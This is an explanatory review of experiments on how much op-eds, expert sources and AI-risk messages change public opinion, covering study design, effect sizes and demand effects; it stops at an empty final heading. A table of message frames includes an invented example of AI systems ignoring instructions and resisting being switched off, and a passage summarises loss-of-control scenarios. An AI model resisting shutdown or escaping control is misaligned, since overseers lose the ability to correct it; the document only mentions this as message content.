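# How much expert op-eds and AI risk messages change opinion: the experimental evidence

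## What a persuasion experiment measures

An op-ed is an opinion article in a newspaper, usually by an outside author with some expertise. The modern form dates from September 1970, when the *New York Times* opened the page opposite its editorials to outside contributors. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) write in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that the aim was to provoke discussion among general readers. Think tanks, companies and campaigners now write many op-eds. People worried about artificial intelligence (AI) write them too, and they also give talks and publish open letters and one-sentence statements with famous signatories.

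A persuasion experiment tests whether a text, such as an op-ed, changes minds. Researchers randomly choose who receives the text, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the answers. This shows only how much the text changed the views of the people who received it. Any shift in national opinion also depends on how many people see the text, and policy depends on much more than opinion.

### Why readers and non-readers make a bad comparison

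People choose what they read, so comparing the views of people who read an op-ed with those of people who did not would be cheaper than an experiment but would not isolate the op-ed's effect. Someone who finishes a long article on the dangers of AI was probably more worried about AI than average before starting it.

Suppose readers of such an article average 5.5 on a 7-point scale of worry and non-readers average 4.0. The gap is 1.5 points. If the readers would have averaged 5.2 without the article, then the article added only 0.3, and the other 1.2 points were there all along. In symbols, write $Y(1)$ for the answer a person would give after reading and $Y(0)$ for the answer the same person would give without reading. Then

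$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid \text{read}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{did not}]}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{read}]}_{\text{effect on readers}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{read}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{did not}]}_{\text{gap that existed anyway}}$$

where $E$ stands for an average. Nobody can observe the last term directly, because nobody sees what the readers would have said had they not read. Researchers can adjust for age, party or education, but they can't adjust for a difference they failed to measure. Bad memory adds to the problem. Coppock and colleagues point out that people report their own reading inaccurately, and that the errors go along with their politics, since those who follow politics closely both see more messages and remember more of them.

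Asking the same people before and after removes some of this, though not all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of this kind, conducted at a book talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. The researchers asked attendees about the risk from AI, their confidence in their answers and the priority the problem deserves, then looked at how the answers shifted. This is a reasonable way to learn how that audience responded to the event. But people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a representative sample of the public, and without a similar group that did not attend, researchers can't separate the effect of the arguments from other effects, such as that of answering the same questions twice.

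Random assignment deals with the gap that existed anyway. If a computer picks at random which 1,000 of 2,000 volunteers will read the op-ed, the two halves will be nearly alike in their prior worry, their education, their interest in politics, and also in everything the researchers never thought to ask about. The last term in the equation is then zero on average. Luck can still leave a small difference between the groups, but researchers can calculate how large a difference luck tends to produce, and it shrinks as the groups grow. (Random assignment does nothing to make the 2,000 volunteers resemble the country. That is a separate problem, and a large random experiment on unusual people remains an experiment on unusual people.)

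### One effect in three units

The average treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between people assigned a text and people assigned another text or none. Researchers report it in several units, which makes results look more different than they are. In a small invented example, ten people in each group say how far they favour a new law on AI.

| Group | Answers, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour) | Average | Share answering 5 or more |
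|---|---|---|---|
| No op-ed | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Op-ed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 4.5 | 60% |

The effect is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 scale points. To compare it with results from other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. The SD in the group without an op-ed is 2, so the effect is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 SD. If an answer of 5 or more counts as support, the op-ed raised support from 40% to 60%, an increase of 20 percentage points (pp).

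All of these figures describe the same twenty answers. The last one sounds by far the most impressive, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. If the researchers had counted only answers of 6 or 7 as support, the shares would be 20% and 30%, and the effect would be 10 points instead of 20. A percentage-point effect depends on how many answers fall just below the cutoff, so it matters whether the researchers chose the cutoff before they saw the data. An effect measured in SDs depends on how much the answers vary. On a question where people mostly agree, with an SD of 1, the same half-point change would be 0.5 SD, twice as large, even though nobody moved any further.

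The 20-point figure is a net change, so it doesn't mean that exactly one reader in five came round. Three readers in ten may have moved into support while one moved out, and the experiment can't show whether this happened, because the readers and the comparison group are different people. An average can even hide strong effects. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of such studies in economics, gives the example of an experiment in which researchers told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so accurate information pushed them in opposite directions, and the two movements partly cancelled in the average. A warning about AI that alarms some readers and strikes others as silly could likewise show little or no average effect.

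### Information, priming and framing

A text can change a reader's answer in several ways. It can provide new information, for instance that the median respondent in one survey of machine learning researchers put a 5% probability on outcomes such as human extinction. It can also bring to mind a consideration that the reader already held but was not thinking about. Psychologists call this priming, and it requires no new facts. A few questions about robots at the start of a survey may make AI feel more important ten questions later. A text can also stress one aspect of a subject over others, which is called framing. For example, "AI will change office work" and "AI will put office workers out of work" may be based on the same forecast.

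Real op-eds combine all of these ingredients. Coppock and colleagues used unaltered published articles, accepting that their design could not show which ingredient changed readers' opinions.

The distinction matters because it should affect how long a change in opinion lasts. Someone who has learned a fact may still know it next month. If a text has merely drawn someone's attention to AI, they will soon be thinking about something else, and their answer should drift back. Baden and Lecheler (2012), in *Fleeting, Fading, or Far-Reaching?*, argue that an effect lasts only if the message durably changes what a person knows, rather than making existing knowledge easier to recall for a while. Coppock and colleagues likewise expected the effects of information to outlast those of priming and framing.

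This prediction is hard to dispute for priming but looks shakier for framing. In *Getting real*, Lecheler and de Vreese followed 625 people for up to two weeks after a framing experiment and found the effects "surprisingly persistent". The frame stressed the economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the European Union. Coppock (2016) reports in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* that it immediately raised support by 1.1 points on a 7-point scale, and that the effect was still 0.81 points two weeks later. Perhaps the frame taught some people an argument they had not met before, in which case it was partly information. That would fit Baden and Lecheler's account, which ties a frame's durability to how familiar it is and how readily the relevant knowledge generally comes to mind. Knowing that a message is a frame is therefore not enough to predict how long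 its effect will last.

Researchers can try to tell priming from real changes of belief in several ways. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking both groups what they believe before the treatment, so that the questions bring the subject to everyone's mind equally. If the people whose beliefs were furthest from the information then move the most, that suggests that they learned from it. Researchers can also ask again in a later survey, when any priming should have worn off. A third method is to give the control group a different text on the same subject, which changes what the result means. Testing an extinction warning against no text measures the combined effect of the warning and of thinking about AI for two minutes, while testing it against a neutral article on AI comes closer to isolating the effect of the warning. The comparison with no text may still be the useful one for a campaigner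 deciding whether to send a message.

### Surveys and ordinary life

Most of these studies are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign the text each participant sees within a survey and then ask questions. Nearly everyone assigned the text at least has it in front of them. In a field experiment, researchers send people something during their ordinary lives or work, where they may ignore it, and measure their opinions or behaviour later.

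That difference alone can greatly shrink the measured effect. If an op-ed moves its readers by 0.5 points, but only one person in ten opens the email containing it, the average effect across everyone sent the email is 0.05 points. This average measures the effect of sending the op-ed rather than reading it, and detecting an effect that small takes a very large sample.

The early evidence on newspapers loosely fits this pattern. In a field experiment that Coppock and colleagues review, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly sent Virginia residents the *Washington Post*, the *Washington Times* or neither. They found little difference in political knowledge, opinions about events or turnout, but either paper increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor, even though the *Washington Times* leans right. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford ran parallel laboratory and field experiments on news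 stories. They found large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but only one of 17 outcomes that they report showed a significant attitude change in the field. Coppock and colleagues suspect that many participants never read what they received, so these results are weak evidence that newspapers don't change the opinions of people who do read them.

### Beliefs, priorities, policies and actions

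"Opinion" covers what people believe, how important they think an issue is, which policies they support, and whether they act, and a message can change one of these without changing the others. A person might read a warning and be convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, but still consider it much less important than the cost of housing. The same person might oppose a new law because rival countries would not follow it, and never sign or write anything. Whether the warning worked depends on which of these its author wanted to change.

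Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured 19 outcomes over three survey experiments, and their list gives a good idea of the range. It includes:

- beliefs about what AI can cause, how likely various outcomes are and how large their impact would be
- the importance of other social issues
- support for AI policies, and for a petition on responsible AI development
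- signing a petition

Signing is the only action among these, and a click inside a survey takes less effort than a phone call to a legislator.

Even a single belief is hard to measure. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They later realised that this question might have conflated how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in their next study. Experiments on "concern about AI" may ask different questions, so readers need to check the wording before comparing results.

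### The main AI risk messages

The messages that researchers have tested differ mostly in the danger they stress. The example sentences here are invented.

| Frame | Example |
|---|---|
| Extinction | "Advanced AI could bring about the end of the human species." |
| Loss of control | "Companies are building AI systems that may ignore our instructions and resist our attempts to switch them off." |
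| Misuse | "Terrorists could use AI to help them build a biological weapon." |
| Present harm: jobs | "Employers are already using AI to do work that they once gave to young graduates." |
| Present harm: bias and misinformation | "Banks and employers rely on AI that treats some groups unfairly, while fake videos mislead voters." |

The best-known extinction message is a statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not describe how extinction would happen.

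A loss-of-control message does describe a mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science commissioned by governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The report classes this as a malfunction. It puts scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and effects on the labour market under "systemic risks", which come from the wide use of AI across society.

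These frames overlap, and researchers divide them differently. Hoes and Gilardi's "existential risk" narrative describes AI systems escaping human control with catastrophic results, so it combines extinction with loss of control. They count deepfake pornography as an immediate risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues classify non-consensual intimate imagery as malicious use. Two experiments on "existential" or "misuse" messages may therefore have tested quite different texts. The texts can also differ in length, vividness and source, in which case a better result for one is only weak evidence that its frame is more effective.

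### Who counts as elite

Many op-ed writers care less about the average reader than about a few hundred people who can act on the argument. Political scientists use "elites" to mean people with unusual influence on policy or expert opinion, such as legislators, officials, journalists and, on this subject, AI researchers. People who are wealthy and educated but lack that influence are not elites in this sense.

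Beyond that core, definitions vary. Hoffmann-Lange (2008), in *Studying Elite vs Mass Opinion*, gives the customary definition of elites as people who hold leading positions in powerful institutions and organisations and can influence important decisions through the resources they control. Furnas and LaPira (2021), in *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, start with people in significant authoritative roles in government and add some people outside it. Coppock and colleagues use "elites" more broadly to include congressional staff, economists, lawyers and policy professionals of all kinds, so their group might include a junior staffer who does not meet Hoffmann-Lange's definition.

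Researchers have tried to list a country's elites, but no agreed list exists. Hoffmann-Lange explains that influence in a modern democracy declines gradually from the centre, with no clear edge, and that the relevant people change with the subject and over time. The officials who matter for farm subsidies are mostly not those who matter for AI, and an AI researcher whom no legislator had heard of five years ago may now testify before committees. Without a list, researchers cannot draw a random sample of elites as pollsters do with voters. They write to the people whose addresses they can find, and some reply. Researchers can still choose at random which of them read the op-ed, so the comparison within the group is sound, but any "effect on elites" they find is an effect on the elites who replied.

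## How much an op-ed changes the minds of its readers

Coppock and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether op-eds change readers' opinions on policy when they published their op-ed experiment in 2018. Their experiment is still the main evidence on the question.

They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $1 for each survey. Chance put each person in one of six groups of roughly 600. Five groups read one op-ed each, and the sixth read nothing. Everyone then answered the same questions on all five subjects. (The researchers repeated the questions 10 and 30 days later, when about half of the immediate effect remained.)

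The op-eds had all appeared in national publications and took libertarian positions, which favour less government and freer markets. The researchers kept the masthead, typeface and byline so that participants would see roughly what a newspaper reader would see. Participants spent an average of two to four minutes reading, depending on the op-ed's length.

| Subject | Author and outlet | Author's argument | Main question, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
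|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Randal O'Toole, *Newsweek* | User fees, not general taxes, should pay for railways and other infrastructure | Should the government spend more or less on transportation and infrastructure? (7 = a lot less) |
| Climate | Richard Lindzen, *Wall Street Journal* | Politicians bully scientists who challenge alarming claims, and natural causes also contribute to climate change | Is climate change a crisis or not a problem? (7 = not a problem at all) |
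| Flat tax | Senator Rand Paul, *Wall Street Journal* | One tax rate of about 14% on incomes over $50,000 would remove loopholes and help everyone | Do you favour or oppose a flat tax? (7 = strongly favour) |
| Veterans | Michael Cannon and Christopher Preble, *New York Times* | Vouchers for private insurance should replace the government's health system for veterans | How much confidence do you have in the Department of Veterans Affairs to care for veterans? (7 = none at all) |
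| Wall Street | Thaya Knight, *USA Today* | Bankers help to move investment to the companies that need it | How much confidence do you have in bankers and brokers to do the right thing? (7 = a great deal) |

The researchers picked the main question for each topic in their pre-analysis plan. They also combined it with three or four related questions into a composite scale, using factor analysis, which gives more weight to questions whose answers tend to go together. The composite has an SD of 1 in the control group, so shifts on it are measured in SDs.

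### The immediate effects

All five op-eds moved their readers toward the author, and by amounts far too large to put down to luck.

| Subject | Control group's average | Readers' average | Effect in scale points | Effect on the composite, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 2.90 | 3.34 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Climate | 2.77 | 3.20 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Flat tax | 3.74 | 4.59 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Veterans | 4.50 | 5.27 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
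| Wall Street | 2.62 | 3.53 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Paul's article moved readers almost twice as many scale points as O'Toole's, but the two effects are equal in standard deviations. Answers to the flat-tax question varied more than answers to the question on O'Toole's topic, and the composite also includes other questions, on which answers may have shifted by different amounts.

Readers can move toward an author's view without agreeing with it. The average answer crossed the scale's midpoint of 4 only on the flat tax. After reading Knight's defence of Wall Street, people still had little confidence in bankers on average. Lindzen's readers still placed climate change closer to "crisis" than to "not a problem at all".

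The Amtrak and climate op-eds had the smallest effects in scale points, and on both subjects the main question did not closely match the op-ed's argument. O'Toole wanted users to pay for infrastructure, but the researchers asked how much the government should spend. Lindzen wrote largely about the treatment of dissenting scientists, but they asked how serious climate change is. Paul proposed a flat tax, and they asked about that directly. How well the question matched the argument may explain some of the variation in effects. But many Americans already had firm views on climate change, which could also explain the weak result there, and five op-eds are too few to separate the two explanations.

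The op-eds had close to zero effect on opinions about subjects other than their own. Five op-eds and five main questions give 20 such comparisons, and two were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. In the larger of the two, people who read about Wall Street became slightly more confident in the Department of Veterans Affairs, a shift of 0.21 scale points away from the libertarian position. On the composite scales, no effect on another subject exceeded 0.12 SD. So the op-eds changed opinions on their own subjects but did not make people more libertarian in general.

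### How a shift becomes "20 percentage points"

Coppock and colleagues counted people as agreeing with the author if they scored above the control group's median on the composite scale. By construction, half of the control group agreed. Among readers of the op-eds, the share was about 70%, averaged over the five subjects. People often quote this difference as a 20-point rise in agreement with the author, although no participant said whether they agreed with an author.

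A little arithmetic shows where the 20 points come from. Suppose that answers follow a bell curve and an op-ed moves everyone by $d$ SDs. If the cutoff for agreement lies $c$ SDs above the control group's average, the share of readers who agree is

$$1 - \Phi(c - d)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The average effect in this experiment was $d = 0.52$. With the cutoff at the median, $c = 0$ and the share is $\Phi(0.52)$, or 70%. So the 20 points and the 0.52 SD are the same finding in different units.

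The researchers had not put this measure in their pre-analysis plan, so they also tried cutoffs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the control group.

| Subject | Easy cutoff (75% of control group agrees) | Median cutoff (50% agrees) | Strict cutoff (25% agrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 12 points | 15 points | 23 points |
| Climate | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Flat tax | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Veterans | 17 | 28 | 29 |
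| Wall Street | 16 | 28 | 27 |
| Average | 13 | 20 | 21 |

The formula predicts averages of 13, 20 and 19 points, very close to the actual averages. The easy cutoff gives the smallest average because fewer people are just below it than just below the other two.

The choice of words matters as much as the choice of cutoff. *This Column Will Probably Change Your Mind*, the researchers' popular account of the study for the Cato Institute, reports that 50% of people who had not read the veterans op-ed agreed with its authors, against 78% of those who had. The 28-point gap is real, but "agreed" should be read only as "answered on the author's side of the control group's median". That definition sets the control group's figure at 50%, which readers are likely to mistake for a fact about American opinion. By the same rule, half of the control group "agreed" with Knight about Wall Street, although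 that group's average confidence in bankers was 2.6 out of 7.

### Democrats and Republicans

The researchers expected Democrats to resist libertarian arguments, and to a degree they did. Averaged over the five op-eds, Republicans moved 0.88 scale points and Democrats 0.58. The difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.09, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But it came mainly from two subjects, Amtrak and the flat tax. On the other three, formal tests could not distinguish the effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents. (The researchers had originally planned to look for such differences with a machine-learning method, and switched to a plain comparison of parties because it was easier to interpret.)

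Paul's article is a good test of whether readers resist an argument from the other party, since its byline named a Republican senator who was then running for president. Coppock (2021), in the draft book *Persuasion in Parallel*, looks at the 860 Democrats and Republicans in the flat-tax and control groups who also answered the 10-day survey. Immediately after reading, the Republicans had moved 1.13 points toward a flat tax and the Democrats 0.54. Coppock argues more broadly that people of all parties respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts. None of the experiments in the book found backlash, in which an argument from the other side makes people more opposed to its position.

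Calling 1.13 and 0.54 "similar amounts" is generous, since the first is about twice the second. Unequal effects can widen the gap between the parties, as happened with the Amtrak op-ed. According to the Cato Institute article, it raised agreement with O'Toole from 42% to 55% among Democrats and from 69% to 89% among Republicans, so the gap grew from 27 points to 34. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the finished book, the political scientist John Sides asks whether movement still counts as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. He points out that the political consequences depend on whether the movement widens or narrows the gap.

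Coppock answers that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey scale. That is true, but it doesn't explain the gap between the parties on Amtrak. On the bell-curve assumption used above, going from 42% to 55% takes a shift of about 0.3 SD, while going from 69% to 89% takes about 0.7 SD, because fewer people are left near the cutoff. The percentages therefore understate the difference between the parties. The results still support the weaker claim that Democrats who read a libertarian op-ed became more libertarian on its subject, which matters more to anyone writing for opponents.

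### Whether the design inflates the effect

Most of the design choices probably raise the estimates, starting with the survey setting, where people are shown op-eds they might not otherwise read. A Democrat who never reads Rand Paul will not move half a point toward a flat tax because of his op-ed. Coppock and colleagues accept this and say their estimates may be an upper bound on the effect in ordinary life. Sides adds in *Conversation Among Critics* that the two parties' opinions often move apart outside survey experiments.

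The 2018 experiment also had no group that read both an op-ed and a reply to it, so it can't show how much of a half-point shift a competent reply would undo. Outside the experiment, readers may see a reply printed beside the op-ed or a rebuttal online the same afternoon.

The choice of questions is a subtler problem. The researchers chose them to be "as closely related to the specific arguments" as possible, using standard survey questions where they could. That is reasonable for testing whether people absorbed an argument, but a broader set of questions would probably have shown less change in opinion. They reply that the results hold whether they use one main question or the whole composite. This rules out a fluke of wording in a single question, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they chose the other questions in the composite the same way.

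The researchers compared each op-ed's readers with a control group that read nothing, and also with all the other participants, most of whom had read a different op-ed. The two comparisons gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the effect didn't come from reading just any article. But no group read a neutral article on the same subject, so some of the effect may be priming.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, funded the payments to participants. Two of the three researchers worked there, and Cato scholars wrote four of the five op-eds. Cato places hundreds of op-eds a year, so it has an obvious interest in evidence that they work. But it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, and the researchers registered most of their analyses beforehand and made their data public. These safeguards make it hard to skew the analysis,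 but they do not cover the choice of op-eds. All five had already been accepted by editors at national publications, so they are not a random sample, and the experiment cannot show how an average op-ed would do. The researchers expect liberal and conservative op-eds to work equally well, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

### Whether participants were trying to please

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want. Such effects seem a natural worry here, because someone who has just read a thousand words in favour of a flat tax and is then asked about one can probably guess the experiment's purpose. People on Mechanical Turk also depend on the approval of whoever posts the task. The near-zero effects on other subjects are not evidence against a demand effect, because a participant eager to please would have known which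 answer to change only on the subject of the op-ed.

Coppock and colleagues rely mainly on the later surveys to address whether participants were just trying to please the researchers. Participants did not see the op-ed again, and half of those in the 10-day survey first took part in an unrelated experiment, meant to distract them from their earlier answers and from guessing the study's purpose. A wish to please should have faded by then, yet about half of the effect remained. This is decent evidence that the effect was not all politeness, but weaker evidence about the half that disappeared.

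The most direct test comes from Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people, partly on Mechanical Turk, and randomly told some participants what the hypothesis was. If people try to help, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two effects:

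$$(\text{treated} - \text{control})_{\text{told}} - (\text{treated} - \text{control})_{\text{not told}}$$

It was indistinguishable from zero. In some versions the researchers told participants to expect an increase or a decrease, and this made no difference either. Offering an extra 25 cents for answers that fitted the hypothesis sometimes increased the effects, but not on average across all the experiments.

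Gaurav Sood, quoted in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), thinks the explanation is that many participants did not take in what the researchers told them. Without being told, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In one of the experiments, telling participants the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points. If only those 14 in 100 had learned anything new, and each had shifted their answer by 0.5 SD to help the researchers, the average would have changed by just 0.07 SD, which is easy to miss. Mummolo and Peterson agree that many participants were inattentive, but they find this reassuring, because people who aren't paying attention can't tailor their answers to what researchers want.

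That reassurance does not apply well to op-eds. None of the five experiments used one. The closest was a news article about a white supremacist rally, one version of which stressed free speech. More importantly, an op-ed can persuade only people who read it with some care, and those readers are also the best able to guess the study's purpose.

Psychologists have found demand effects more often. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average the cues moved answers 0.21 SD toward the hypothesis, but results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 SD toward it to 0.46 SD away from it. Subtracting the full 0.21 from the op-ed average of 0.52 would leave about 0.3 SD, although the climate effect would nearly vanish.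 This correction is harsh, because participants in the op-ed experiment received no such explicit cues. The most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Demand effects may well account for some of the immediate shift in the op-ed experiment, but probably not most of it.

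### The correction note

*Errata*, an undated note on the 2018 article, lists ten mistakes. Three are misprinted names in the references. The other seven are sentences that disagree with the article's tables, and in each case the table is right. The corrected figures come from the study's public data.

The corrections to the mass-public experiment are small. The article gave the number of participants as 3,567 in one place, but it was 3,571. It also reported the average effects in its two experiments, one on the public and one on a sample of elites, as "between 0.30 and 0.50" SD, but they were 0.52 for the public and 0.28 for the elites. The errors about the elites are more serious. The article overstated the significance of one result, miscounted the effects on other subjects, and wrongly reported that elites spent 25 to 45 seconds less on the op-eds than the public did. Elites spent 17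 seconds less on average, and they spent longer than the public on the veterans piece.

None of the corrections changes a conclusion, but they matter to anyone quoting the study, because the wrong figures are in the running text, where people tend to look. Reproducing the numbers from the same data checks only the arithmetic, not whether new participants and new op-eds would give the same answer.

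### Later experiments find smaller effects

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on the general public with a new set of published op-eds. The most similar studies used other kinds of text, and their effects are mostly much smaller.

Coppock writes that people usually move about five percentage points, or a tenth of an SD, in response to something like an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding. The average effect in his 2018 op-ed experiment was five times that. He reached the lower figure after reviewing 23 persuasion experiments, including that one, so he evidently regards its effects as unusually large.

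*Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), which comes closest in method, randomly assigned Americans to read partisan articles with Fox News or MSNBC branding, or articles about grocery shopping. On marijuana laws, the Fox article moved readers 0.13 SD toward its position and the MSNBC article 0.06, though neither effect was clearly different from zero. On breaking up large technology companies, a pair of Fox articles moved readers 0.21 SD and a pair of MSNBC articles 0.03. Of those who read the Fox articles, 53% wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 59% of those who read about grocery shopping. The four effects average about 0.11 SD, almost exactly Coppock's rule of thumb.

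Several differences might explain the gap between 0.11 and 0.52. Jeong and colleagues asked broad sets of questions on each subject, while the op-ed researchers looked for questions close to each argument. Jeong's comparison group also read something, and the participants came from a national survey panel. Length may also matter, since the marijuana article was short and Paul's op-ed ran to 1,000 words. The political scientist Diana Mutz recalls in *Conversation Among Critics* that old studies found longer messages more persuasive even when they added nothing new. Nobody has varied these features one at a time with op-eds, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

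Much of the newest research tests text written by AI. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after either reading a fixed message from an AI or having a conversation with one. These experiments are a poor substitute for a test of op-eds, because the messages had no newspaper or named expert behind them and participants read them inside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the effect was small even after two months. Hidden persuasion by AI is very different from a signed article in the *New York Times*, but the result is another reason to doubt that an op-ed shifts opinion by half an SD in ordinary life.

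## Whether the author's expertise makes the argument more persuasive

The average effect of half an SD in the 2018 op-ed experiment belongs to the whole package of argument, author and newspaper. Comparing one op-ed with another doesn't separate these, because each author wrote a different text. Let $Y(t,s)$ be the answer a person would give after reading text $t$ under author $s$. The difference between two real op-eds is then

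$$E[Y(t_1,s_1)] - E[Y(t_2,s_2)] = \underbrace{E[Y(t_1,s_1)] - E[Y(t_2,s_1)]}_{\text{difference the text makes}} + \underbrace{E[Y(t_2,s_1)] - E[Y(t_2,s_2)]}_{\text{difference the author makes}}$$

Both terms on the right contain $E[Y(t_2,s_1)]$, the average answer after reading the second text under the first author's name. No newspaper printed that version, so we can't measure this average using real op-eds.

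In writing about AI, the argument an article makes is especially closely tied to who wrote it. In the Swedish articles that *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines, politicians and people from campaign groups never wrote about long-term risk. Academics in mathematics, economics or philosophy wrote most of the articles on that subject, and computer scientists wrote none. A Swedish reader who found the long-term warnings more convincing than the other articles might therefore have been persuaded by the writers' academic standing rather than by their argument.

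An experimenter can create the missing version by randomly assigning different authors' names to the same text. This usually means misleading some participants about who wrote it, then telling them afterwards that they were misled.

### One text, several authors

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was a human policy expert, told others that it was an expert AI model, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

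The label made little difference. Support rose about 1 point more when the author was labelled a human expert than when it was labelled an AI (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). By subtraction, the human expert label raised support about 1.2 points more than no label. About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, so the small difference wasn't due to people ignoring the labels.

Two features of the design probably shrank the difference. Both labels described an expert, so no group read the same text attributed to someone with no relevant knowledge. The researchers had also asked the AI to use expert endorsements as a persuasive technique, so even the unlabelled text relied partly on experts' authority.

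Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar test with a warning about AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of two texts. One described how AI could save energy in buildings, and the other warned that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Each text had two nearly identical versions, one citing scientists and the other a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

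| Text | Effect with scientists as the source | Effect with the news as the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI uses too much energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the text moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the source moved it by at most 2. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and chance could easily produce one such result. One sentence in the discussion implies that the source did matter, but it contradicts the abstract and the results and is evidently missing a "not". Brodeur and colleagues also cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner, Elmes and Read, who compared four messengers differing in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger did not matter there either, but the framing did.

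This is decent evidence that swapping one respectable, unnamed source for another changes little. It is weaker evidence about famous names or sources the reader dislikes. The result may also depend on the text giving reasons, because readers with a page of argument to judge need to rely less on the author's title than readers who know only what the experts concluded.

### When the experts' opinion is the whole message

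A consensus message tells people how many experts agree, as in "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real", and contains almost no argument. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, reading one such message raised people's estimate of the scientific agreement by 0.55 SD on average, and their belief in the fact itself by 0.12 SD.

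The first number comes close to measuring comprehension, since the message contains the answer. The second, about a fifth as large, is closer to what a campaigner wants. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants, has the same pattern. The message corrected misperceptions by 0.47 SD and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action. It worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists and on people on the political right, perhaps because they had more to learn about how much scientists agree.

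Some people may not see why agreement among scientists should count as evidence. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. They taught some participants why consensus is informative and how to recognise it, then had them read a news article reporting a scientific consensus. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically modified food than the article alone, but it may not have helped on climate change.

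Economists have a harder time persuading the public. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* summarises a comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, who found an average gap of 35 percentage points between economists and the American public on policy questions. About three in four members of the public thought that a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing jobs, compared with 11% of the economists. The gap was widest where economists agreed most among themselves. Many people may never have heard what economists think, so the gap alone doesn't show that they reject expert opinion.

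Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues. They found lukewarm trust in economists and small to moderate changes in opinion. Hearing the general public's views changed people's opinions about as much as hearing economists' views did. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) replicated this in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, and found that people gave economists' views more weight after the researchers made them less sure of their own knowledge.

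Even ordinary citizens can serve as the authority. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* reports five studies in which participants learned how opinions had changed among citizens who took part in a consensus conference, but received no new information about the merits of the policies. Participants' opinions still shifted on several of the policies.

One explanation that Meyers and colleagues discuss is that people defer to experts on how to do something but not on whether to do it. They might let an economist decide how to trade efficiently with another country, but not whether to trade with it. Experts who write op-eds on AI usually want both kinds of deference, since they estimate a danger and then recommend a law. If the explanation is right, their credentials should do more to persuade readers of the estimate than of the need for the law.

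### Whether AI has a consensus to report

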